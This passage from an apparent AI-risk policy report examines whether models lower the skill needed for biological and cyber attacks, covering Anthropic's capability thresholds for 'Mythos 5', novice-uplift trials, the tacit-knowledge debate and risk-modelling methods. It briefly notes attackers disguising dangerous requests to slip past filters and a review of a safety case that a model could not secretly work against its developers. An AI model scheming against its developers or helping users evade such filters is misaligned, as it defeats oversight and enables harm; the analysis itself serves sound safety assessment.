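The institute also warned that developers should become less confident in an inability argument as results get closer to the threshold. One reason is sampling error. Suppose the threshold is 60% of all tasks of a certain kind, and the developer tests the model on 50 of them. If the model completes 30%, its true success rate is almost certainly below the threshold. If it completes 55%, there is about a one in four chance that its true rate is above 60%, assuming the developer has no other evidence. Another reason is that the tasks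 may not represent a real attack well, which matters little when a model fails nearly everything but a great deal when it nearly reaches the threshold.

Developers can also lose the ability to argue that a model lacks dangerous capabilities. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

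### The June 2026 verdict on Mythos 5

Anthropic released one model in two forms in June 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and had extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 was only for vetted partners and had some of those safeguards removed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair reports test results and gives the company's verdict on both thresholds.

Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1. It says that it is hard to be fully confident either way, but that it would need compelling evidence to decide otherwise. This reverses the usual burden of proof, since the company no longer waits for tests to show that a model is dangerous. Anthropic has also stopped relying on novices' lack of skill to prevent attacks with known weapons, although trials with novices are still the most direct way to find out whether lack of skill still prevents them. Its risk case now depends on safeguards,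 such as filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who is exempt from them, and protection against theft of the model.

Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2 but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Written tests were no longer very reassuring. On one knowledge test, the model scored 0.56, while experts had averaged 0.22. On another, its prediction score was better than those of at least nine in ten of the 57 skilled people who had taken the test.

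The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 might be able to replace specialists came from an exercise on a protective problem rather than a harmful one. Six biologists with PhDs each worked with an expert in using AI, and every pair had access to the model. Three of the pairs included a specialist in the subject. After 16 hours, two of the three pairs without a specialist scored higher than all three pairs with one on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

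With only six pairs, this is weak evidence that generalists do better than specialists. If the ranking had been luck, generalists would still have taken the top two places one time in five. But CB-2 only requires the specialists' advantage to disappear, not that generalists do better, and the exercise showed no sign of a large advantage. Since every pair had the model, the exercise couldn't measure how big the specialists' advantage would have been without the model.

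The model stayed below the threshold mainly because it rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new and was poor at evaluating plans. For example, it gave overly optimistic timelines and went ahead with plans in which it had identified flaws. Users needed their own expertise to tell its promising ideas from speculation.

The verdict depends on scarce expertise because Anthropic argues that the model makes serious mistakes and that a team without a top specialist would miss too many of them. It adds that getting the best scientific work out of a model still takes a lot of skill in both science and the use of AI.

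Some of that skill could become unnecessary even if models don't improve. Anthropic expected that better prompts and supporting software could probably fix some problems its testers found, such as invented citations. One skilled person could build that software and share it, which is how most of the earlier skill barriers fell. The lack of original ideas seems harder to fix this way. When Anthropic tested the next version in September, better prompts and software helped somewhat, but this weakness remained even after persistent effort.

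Nobody tried to make anything the model designed, so Anthropic doesn't know whether the designs would have worked. They may have been worse than the graders thought, or the flaws the graders saw may not have mattered.

### A threshold that changed two weeks earlier

Anthropic revised the definition of CB-2 on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it released Mythos 5. Anthropic (2026) said the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database of company policies, Anthropic presented the change as a clarification.

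Anthropic's old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) points out. The new one is narrower and covers only AI that can take an expert's place. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It is hard to see how the model could have stayed below the old threshold, although the match isn't exact because the old wording was about moderately resourced teams with expert support.

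The AI commentator Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called substitution a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering only that scenario. For example, suppose 20 teams already have a top specialist, and each has a 1% chance of building a weapon. If a model triples that chance, the expected number of weapons rises from 0.2 to 0.6, even though no team has replaced its specialist. Under the new wording, a developer could still correctly report that the model is below the threshold.

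There is also a case for the new wording. "Significantly help" is so vague that a good search engine might qualify. Replacing a specialist is a clearer threshold, though it may still be too high. A model that met it would make misuse possible for teams that could not have recruited a specialist.

The change mattered less in practice than it might have because Anthropic added safeguards anyway. Under its policy, a model at CB-2 should have protections for a wider range of uses, and Anthropic gave Fable 5 new filters on advanced biology. When a filter is triggered in Anthropic's apps, an older, weaker model answers instead.

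The verdict mattered more for security. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect models at CB-2 well enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to succeed in stealing them. It says a highly capable state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of getting Mythos 5 without its safeguards. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have fallen short of its own recommendation, though it has never promised to follow these recommendations regardless of what competitors do.

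### The September and November models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, reached the same conclusion "with some uncertainty". The company ran the team exercise again with five biologists, two of them specialists. This time the specialists did slightly better, but graders couldn't reliably tell whose work was whose, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concluded that generalists with the model could largely make up for their lack of expertise, at least on this problem, but that specialists were still better at noticing small technical problems.

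Anthropic also had experts rate how much the model helped them, from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (the rare insights of a world-leading expert). Biologists gave it a median of 2. Two of the chemists thought it was as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given an Anthropic model a 4.

The card lists two more weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying. Mythos 5.1 sometimes misrepresented the findings of real papers, though it almost never invented citations. It also presented guesses without labeling them as guesses. A user needs to know the field to catch either error. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its mistakes, while others carried them forward.

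In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2 as well. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. In two exercises, 27 of 32 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. On the problem for which Mowshowitz gives scores, a team of specialists wrote the best report, and no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that the reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for those written with Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model. These figures can't be compared with June's 40 to 95 days because the problem was different.

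Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but asked what result would have led to the opposite one. This is a serious gap, because CB-2 specifies the attackers and what they would have to achieve, but Anthropic has published no score at which it would say a model had crossed the threshold. Each model does a little better than the last, and each time Anthropic has to decide whether the combined improvement is now enough. Mowshowitz doubts that this method will give warning before a model crosses the threshold. Proposals for intermediate warning levels try to address this problem.

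### How few people the verdict depends on

An outside review of the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, also from September, agreed that the model was probably below CB-2. Its main criticism was that the verdict rested mostly on the opinions of a few experts, perhaps fewer than ten. Only three had assessed the chemical side, and one disagreed completely with the other two. With so few experts, replacing one or two could change the overall impression.

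Automated tests would be faster and less subjective, but the existing ones aren't enough to settle the question. Models already do better than most experts on some of them. Anthropic plans to drop another because it increasingly doubts that a good score means a design would work in reality. In the template's terms, that proxy task no longer represents the difficult part of an attack. Anthropic calls the automated tests relevant to CB-2 "necessary but not sufficient".

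The reviewers also suspected that one automated test underestimated the model. The people who took it had two to three hours, worth several hundred dollars at a specialist's pay, while the model was allowed about $50 of computing per attempt. Models often do better on hard problems with more computing, which a well-funded attacker could easily afford. A developer's argument that a model can't do something is therefore weak if the developer hasn't tried hard to get the model to succeed.

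Finally, the reviewers objected that Anthropic had not published any independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although it had given outsiders access to assess other dangers. An outside group, Frontier Design, helped run the September team exercise, but that is not an independent assessment of all the evidence. The November exercises had 32 participants instead of nine, which partly addresses the complaint about numbers and makes the results less dependent on luck. Anthropic still decides how to interpret those results.

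### Safeguards also depend on attackers' skill

Developers who add safeguards still have to make assumptions about expertise, because skilled attackers are better able to get around safeguards. Anthropic writes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. Filters should therefore work better against the beginners in CB-1 than against the expert teams in CB-2.

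Stricter filters also block more legitimate work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85%. Anthropic wanted to stop blocking harmless questions, and the model still refused work that could be used for harm in fields such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic kept the two-version arrangement in November, offering Fable 5.2 to everyone and letting biomedical researchers apply for access to Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

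Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. The Next Web reports that Anthropic disclosed in August that an error had kept its filters against biological weapons from running on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors tested and rated its models. The error lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, and the contractors had some 133 million exchanges with the models in that time. Outside companies had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic says many of those companies couldn't have stopped "even CB-1 threat actors" from being hired.

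Anthropic used an AI model to search the exchanges for harmful content. Most of what it flagged came from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the 62 remaining conversations and a sample of the safety tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse. How reassuring that is depends on how much the search missed. If any of the contractors had wanted to build a weapon during those eleven months, the main obstacles would have been what they still couldn't do with the model's help and other barriers, such as getting materials.

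## Does AI lower the skill needed? Trials with novices and recorded attacks

Researchers can measure how much AI helps novices by giving some of them an AI model and others only the internet. In 2024 RAND reported that using the language models then available did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. Two later experiments with newer models produced results that seem at first to contradict each other.

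### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people from the Boston area. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Between June and August 2025, they each had up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions to attempt five tasks modelled on the steps of making a virus.

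Of the 153 participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Neither group was taught the techniques or told which materials to use, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to multiplying it by about 2.6.

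On individual tasks, the AI group usually did a little better. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in a model they chose after seeing the data. It suggests that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

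The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. This is less impressive than it sounds because the steps come in sequence, so a group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead for several steps without further help.

Before the trial, subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. The prediction for AI was much too high. If the true rate had been 27%, about 21 people with AI would have been expected to finish, and the chance of four or fewer finishing would have been about one in a million. Like some earlier warnings, the prediction overestimated how far the need for skill had fallen, at least for the models of mid-2025.

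But with so few people finishing, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would require about 320 people in each group, four times as many as the trial had.

Participants in both groups, with and without AI, rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. As the weeks passed, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it became surer that it would have helped. Those who used AI most were no better at growing cells than those who used it little. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies, helped fund the trial and advised on its design, but had no authority over the design.

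### Up to 13 hours at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult, computer-based biology problems. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between AI and the internet alone. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. Most of them did one long task, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

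Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They label the interval an odds ratio, and the 4.16 appears to be one too. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or about 3.4 times as high, while the odds of a right answer rose almost fourfold, from about 1:19 to about 1:5. The gain is large on either measure, but novices with AI still got more than four-fifths of the answers wrong.

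Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four problem sets that experts attempted. On a test of practical virology problems, for example, they scored 0.277, against 0.222 for experts and 0.051 for novices without AI. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't use AI. The comparison shows how much the models helped, but a terrorist group that recruited an expert could give that expert the same models.

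The AI models often scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them. Safeguards seem to have been little obstacle, since 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past them. However, a count of refused requests would be stronger evidence than participants not mentioning a problem.

On one of the eight sets, AI made no clear difference: the score was 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that set at the start, so part of AI's advantage elsewhere may have come from finding the right information. This evidence is weak, because the researchers had also left out part of the instructions by mistake.

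### Why both results can be right

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 153 | 57 |
| Setting | Laboratory, eight weeks | Computer, up to 13 hours per task |
| Comparison group | Internet without AI | Internet without AI |
| Success with AI | 5.2% | Just over 17% |
| Success without AI | 6.6% | About 5% |
| Effect of AI (95% interval) | 0.79 times (0.24–2.62) | 4.16 times (2.63–6.87), apparently as odds |

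The obvious explanation for the difference is that people in one experiment were graded on their answers, while those in the other had to do the physical work. Better models can't explain it, since both experiments used much the same models, from around mid-2025.

This doesn't fully explain why the advantage vanished. Suppose finishing a project takes a correct plan and manual skill, and one novice in ten has the skill. If 5% of internet users and 17% of AI users find a correct plan in an afternoon, then 0.5% and 1.7% will finish. Both success rates are much lower, but AI users still finish 3.4 times as often.

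The difference in time allowed could explain the rest. Over eight weeks, perhaps 60% of internet users and 70% of AI users would find a correct plan, so 6% and 7% would finish. (All these figures except the 5% and 17% are invented.) AI would then help a lot in the first few hours but make little difference by the end of the eight weeks. Someone planning an attack may well have that long, so the longer experiment is closer to the case that matters.

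### Wrong advice

Poor advice from the models was another reason for the laboratory result. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a reanalysis by RAND and SecureBio, compared the AI group's conversations with the models with the participants' laboratory notebooks. SecureBio is a biosecurity organisation whose staff had also worked on the computer study.

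A later analysis looked closely at one task, which began with choices that people could make at a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 77 people with AI as choosing correctly, but only 12 went on to succeed, so most of the failures seemed to come from a lack of practical skill. The notebooks showed, however, that only 29 people had used a plan that could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% (12 of 56) that the original count implied.

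Of the 65 people who failed, 17 never asked for any materials, 31 used a plan that couldn't have worked, and 17 had a workable plan but didn't finish. Lack of practical skill is the most direct explanation only for the last group, about a quarter of the failures. If the 31 people with a bad plan had received a good one, and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12.

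That is probably too optimistic, because people who chose a bad plan may also have been less careful at the bench. The 41% is also uncertain, because with only 29 people the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 59%. The models frequently gave incorrect advice, but participants may have made some of the bad choices themselves. These counts cover only the AI group, so they don't show whether people who had only the internet planned any better.

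Rodriguez and colleagues say that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions much better. They suggest that a new trial could find more uplift. The 2025 trial is therefore a poor guide to current models, but better advice doesn't guarantee better laboratory work. In 2025, too, the models' high scores on written tests led people to expect more from them than the trial found.

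### The dispute over tacit knowledge

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2026) extends her earlier doubts about CRISPR to AI. She argues that written instructions leave out much of the skill in biology, which belongs to people, teams and organisations. In her view, AI merely produces more instructions, and beginners can't tell which are wrong, while experts still have to test them in the laboratory.

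Her main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon. A Russian institute designed it, then sent samples and extensive written procedures to a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The plant's staff couldn't produce the weapon from these alone. Production took five years, and the staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the plant's equipment, staff and surroundings took three years of testing, apparently included in the five, and the result still differed from the original.

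She gives more examples in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. Leading virologists at a new Soviet institute needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced colleagues training them. American veterans told her that it had taken them about two decades. A former Soviet scientist at first assured her that a terrorist group could easily make an anthrax weapon, but changed his mind after she asked him to describe every stage. The story is a good reason to distrust an expert's first answer, though an interviewer with strong views can also influence how the expert revises it.

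The Stepnogorsk case shows that written instructions weren't enough even for a state with trained staff. But the staff were trying to mass-produce a military weapon, which is much harder than making what a small group would need for a single attack. The visiting scientists could also look at a problem and answer questions, and people who worry about AI think a model could partly take over that role, though a Soviet example can't show whether they are right.

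Brent and McKelvey argue in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025) that safety assessments are wrong to assume that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge. They point to people who did complex technical work without formal training, including the Norwegian extremist who made his own explosives in 2011. They also report that three AI models, all now at least two years old, could accurately guide a user through a difficult virology procedure.

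The Norwegian case shows that untrained people sometimes succeed, but nobody has counted those who tried and failed. Explosives, unlike pathogens, also don't have to be kept alive. The claim about accurate guidance is hard to reconcile with the reanalysis, which found that newer models often misled people. The two may differ because specialists know what to ask and novices don't. If so, the models' accuracy depends partly on the user's skill, which is close to what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says.

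SecureBio's argument is narrower and, I think, harder to dismiss.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, object that "tacit knowledge" covers both skills that take days to learn and skills that take years. They estimate that a beginner needs days to learn basic hand techniques with supervision, or weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole procedure and recognise common problems takes weeks to months, and learning to work out why something has failed in a new way takes years. They believe that the simplest way to misuse biology needs only the basic skills, and that inexperience is therefore a weak safeguard.

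To show that these skills are common, Jia and colleagues note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related fields in 2022. The laboratory trial is better evidence, because those students had teachers and the trial's participants did not. More than half of the group without AI learned to grow cells within eight weeks, although Hong and colleagues had expected this to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But hardly anyone in either group completed all the core tasks. The trial therefore supports Jia and colleagues about basic skills and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley about longer projects, but it can't show whether an attacker would need only basic skills or would have to complete a longer project.

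In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera says she thinks the skill barrier is real today but not permanent. Even the most sceptical experts she interviewed expected laboratory robots to lower it eventually. A reader who had worked with DNA replied that she exaggerated the difficulty, and that ordinary coordination and basic training were enough for most of the work.

*Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents already turn requests in ordinary language into experiments. People still built the laboratory, prepared its materials and dealt with some breakdowns, so the person making the request was relying on somebody else's skill. A laboratory is also expensive to copy, unlike an app. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents and found that such agents can begin to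 operate specialised biology software.

Further experiments could help settle the dispute. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's view would gain support if researchers repeated the 2025 trial with models that gave correct advice and novices still failed about as often. It would also gain support if people who could do each task separately failed to combine them into one project, which the trial didn't require. Brent and McKelvey's view and SecureBio's would both gain support if novices with AI completed the core tasks several times as often as novices without it. SecureBio's view would also gain support if most novices could complete those tasks without AI given six months instead of two.

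The Soviet example suggests another test, in which researchers would send written instructions for a harmless procedure to several laboratories that had never done it, then give half of them an AI model and the other half a visiting scientist. If the laboratories with AI got the procedure working almost as quickly as those with a visitor, AI would have supplied most of what the visitor knew.

### Cyberattacks

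The public record of AI misuse in biology consists mainly of requests for help. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. These cases show some interest, but not how skilled the users were or whether they could have carried out the work.

Criminals and states already use AI in real cyberattacks. In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) predicted that AI would make it easier for novices to take up cybercrime. It also predicted, in *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI*, that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years.

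The expected surge in attacks was hard to see at first. On 22 September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been fixing flaws at a record rate since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Experts still hadn't seen one by 3 November, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later, the NCSC announced that it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

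So the rise had apparently begun while people were still reporting no rise. A delay of about two months is short compared with the delays in counting faked photographs or printed guns, but automated attacks can do a lot in two months. The 2024 forecast is harder to score because its two years ended in January 2026, and the NCSC's announcement doesn't include the number of attacks before or after that date.

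The NCSC explained its finding in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). Attackers were using software that specialists had designed to test their own defences, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to AI. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that these tools worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They were also easy to detect, at least for now. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

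*UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) also describes attackers who increasingly delegate work to machines. The extra attacks appear to be straining defenders. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reports that some companies don't have the staff to help everyone who asks, though others disagree that the industry is struggling.

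### Who the attackers are

None of this shows how skilled the attackers are. If 100 experienced criminals each carry out one attack a month and the monthly total then rises to 300, the same 100 people may be using AI to work three times as fast, or 200 beginners may have joined them. The skill barrier has fallen only in the second case.

The NCSC's wording fits the first explanation slightly better. The NCSC said the tools "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to", which suggests that the typical attacker could already do these things. But it also said the tools contributed to "an uplift in capability", and something routine for a typical attacker may be new to a beginner. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use the most prominent of these tools. State-sponsored groups presumably had skilled people already, so at least some users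 weren't novices.

Arrests could provide better evidence. If many of the people caught had no earlier record of hacking and no training in computing, as with the teenagers who printed guns, that would suggest AI had made up for their lack of skill. Investigators could also check whether attacks came from more separate groups or from the same groups working faster. Both methods would miss attackers skilled enough to avoid being identified.

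The finding that AI-assisted attacks aren't novel may also soon be out of date. On 1 December, a week after reporting the rise, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The test had no deliberately planted flaw. This was a demonstration by experts rather than a case of misuse, and it doesn't show that a beginner could get the same result. That would depend partly on whether beginners could get access to models this capable, and on how much the models could do without skilled direction.

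## How much weight to give the claim in an AI risk case

Risk cases sometimes depend on the claim that people who want to misuse a model lack the skill. Neither the trials with novices nor the records of attacks settle whether this is true, so an assessor has to decide how much the claim should count. Six steps make that decision easier to explain and to revise:

1. State the claim with an end date.
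2. Decide whether the barrier is digital, so that others can copy one person's solution, or physical and spread over many stages.
3. Estimate the chance that the barrier will stand until the end date.
4. Recalculate the risk as if the barrier had already fallen.
5. Check whether another barrier would still prevent the harm.
6. Write down in advance what evidence would reopen the judgement.

If the risk would be acceptable even if misuse didn't require rare expertise, the expertise claim hardly matters. Otherwise the risk case depends on the claim, and the developer needs either a second barrier or an early end date for the case, with close monitoring.

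The claim's end date should reflect how long the decision will last. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it within weeks, but the company can't recall a model whose files it has published. A claim about a published model therefore has to hold for as long as people might use the model, probably several years.

### A worked estimate

In this example every number is invented. The number of attempts at some serious harm each year is:

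attempts = able people × share who want to do harm × share of those who try

Suppose 1,000 people are able to attempt a given kind of misuse, one in 10,000 of them wants to, and a tenth of those try in a given year. That makes 0.01 attempts a year, or one a century. If a tenth of attempts succeed, we should expect one success every 1,000 years.

Now suppose an AI model removes the skill barrier and the number of people with the ability grows to 100,000. If nothing else changes, there is one attempt a year, with 100 expected successes per 1,000 years.

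But newcomers would probably succeed less often than experts. If 1% of their attempts succeed instead of 10%, the 99,000 newcomers add 9.9 successes per 1,000 years, for a total of about 11. If only 0.1% succeed, the total is about 2. The able group is a hundred times larger in all these cases, but the risk rises by a factor of about 100, 11 or 2, depending on how often newcomers succeed. An assessor therefore needs evidence about their success rate as well as their number.

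### How long the barrier might last

If a barrier has the same chance of falling at any time, the chance that it still stands after a given number of years is:

chance = exp(−rate × years)

The historical record suggests that barriers fall at a rate of about 4% a year if they involve physical work and 13% if they involve only software. The table uses both rates. Its last two columns give the expected successes per 1,000 years at the end of the period, allowing for the chance that the barrier has fallen by then.

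| Period | Rate of falling | Chance the barrier stands | If newcomers succeed 1% of the time | If newcomers succeed as often as experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4% a year | 96% | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| 1 year | 13% a year | 88% | 2.2 | 13 |
| 5 years | 4% a year | 82% | 2.8 | 19 |
| 5 years | 13% a year | 52% | 5.7 | 48 |

Suppose the developer has promised to keep the risk below 5 per 1,000 years. With newcomers at 1%, a software barrier is enough for a one-year decision but not a five-year one.

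If newcomers do as well as experts, the risk is almost five times today's level even when the barrier has a 96% chance of lasting the year. About four-fifths of that risk comes from the 4% chance that the barrier falls, so an assessor who treats the barrier as certain to last would leave out most of the risk.

The formula also assumes that the barrier exists today. A trial with novices can test that assumption, but it can't show whether the barrier will last. If a trial leaves the assessor 95% sure that a physical barrier exists now, the chance that it exists now and will last another five years is 95% × 82%, or 78%.

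### Published models of the same risk

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar calculation. It multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Each factor is estimated first without AI and then with it. Counting attackers separately from attempts makes it possible to distinguish a model that attracts new attackers from one that helps existing attackers work faster. The records of recent cyberattacks don't separate these two effects.

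Most of their inputs are experts' judgements. To test whether reviewers were paying attention, they secretly falsified 3 of the 12 probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This tested only one person, but other assessors could easily repeat it. Experts are also scarce. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a companion paper, used human experts to estimate AI's effect in only one of its attack scenarios and used language models in place of experts in the others.

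Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, start from the time an attacker is willing to spend. They estimate how many novices would give up after a few weeks and how many would continue for months, and then the chance of success after each length of time. Suppose half of all attackers stop after a month, with a 1% chance of success, and half continue for a year, with a 10% chance. The average is 5.5%. If AI raises the two chances to 5% and 12%, the average becomes 8.5%, and two-thirds of the increase comes from the impatient half. (These figures are invented too.)

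The risk model treats safeguards as a delay. If a novice needs 30 days with an unprotected AI model to reach a given chance of success, and getting around a protected model's filters takes another 20 days, then reaching the same chance takes 50 days, and some people will give up first. The developer measures this delay by paying testers to get past the filters.

Clymer and colleagues hold the number of attempts per year fixed. In the worked estimate, almost all the added risk came from additional attempts, so holding the number fixed would leave out that risk. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false but say that developers can make all of them cautious. The cautious choice here would be the number of attempts expected after the skill barrier falls.

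The model also includes its own expertise claim, that the hired testers are better at evading safeguards than novice attackers. This is plausible until somebody publishes a trick that works on every request. Novices then only have to copy the trick, as they copied the files for printed guns.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives real estimates for a case close to the worked example, in which a person acting alone causes an epidemic. He considers a future AI that would enable an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to do the laboratory work and would also help with planning. He estimates that, without further safeguards, the number of able people would rise from 89,000 to 981,000 and the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.05%. The risk grows sevenfold while the number of able people grows elevenfold, partly because he thinks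 most of the newcomers are less likely to try than those already able.

These estimates are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% ranges are 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI and 0.15% to 12.75% with it, so they overlap. Six subject experts and five skilled forecasters reviewed his report, and their middle estimates were 0.1% and 0.6%. Their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be, since they were responding to his.

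### How confident the developer can be

A risk case depends on a series of claims, and small doubts about each add up. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a seven-part fragment of the inability argument about cyberattacks. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, a developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in every part, since 0.993^7 is about 0.95. They doubted that anyone could be that confident in judgements about the future.

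An expertise claim depends on four premises, about need, rarity, motive and future scarcity. If an assessor is 90% sure of each and the doubts are independent, the chance that all four are true is 0.9⁴, or 66%. If the doubts aren't independent, a cautious method is to add the four 10% doubts to get 40%, which means the chance is at least 60%.

Barrett and colleagues point out that these calculations can make a developer seem less confident after splitting one vague claim into five precise ones, even if the argument has improved. The results are more useful for finding the weakest premise than for deciding whether to release a model.

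*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model couldn't secretly work against its developers. The reviewers found that the company had listed doubts about its own argument without estimating how much risk they posed or explaining why that risk was acceptable. They recommend asking developers how confident they are, or at least which parts of the argument they consider weakest. Ideally, reviewers should identify the weakest parts themselves before seeing the developer's answer, so that it doesn't influence them.

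### Would another barrier still hold?

Several barriers can make a risk case stronger if each is enough to prevent the harm. Suppose a harmful project requires both a digital design and difficult physical work. In the table's five-year figures, the design barrier has a 48% chance of falling and the physical barrier an 18% chance. If they fall independently, the chance that both fall is about 9%, which leaves about a 91% chance that at least one still stands.

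But one AI model might help with both the design and the physical work. In the worst case, whenever the physical barrier fails, the design barrier fails too. The chance that at least one holds is then 82%, the same as for the physical barrier alone, so the design barrier adds no protection. An assessor should therefore ask whether the developer tested the second barrier with people who had the model.

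Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that biology has a barrier that AI can't remove. He was responding to *Who Should We Fear More*, which warned about weak but numerous actors but conceded that a single much harder step could invalidate the warning. Montague thinks that step is finding out how a new organism would spread in the outside world. He says this takes real-world data that no amount of intelligence can replace, and that only actors with large resources could collect it.

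If he is right, poorly funded groups still couldn't cause a worldwide catastrophe with a new organism, even with all the laboratory skill they needed. But he argues from general principles, and his estimate that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than earlier ones isn't based on measurements. His argument also doesn't apply to known diseases or to smaller attacks. A developer could use it to support a narrow claim about new organisms, but not a general claim that a model can't help with biological weapons.

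### What would reopen the judgement

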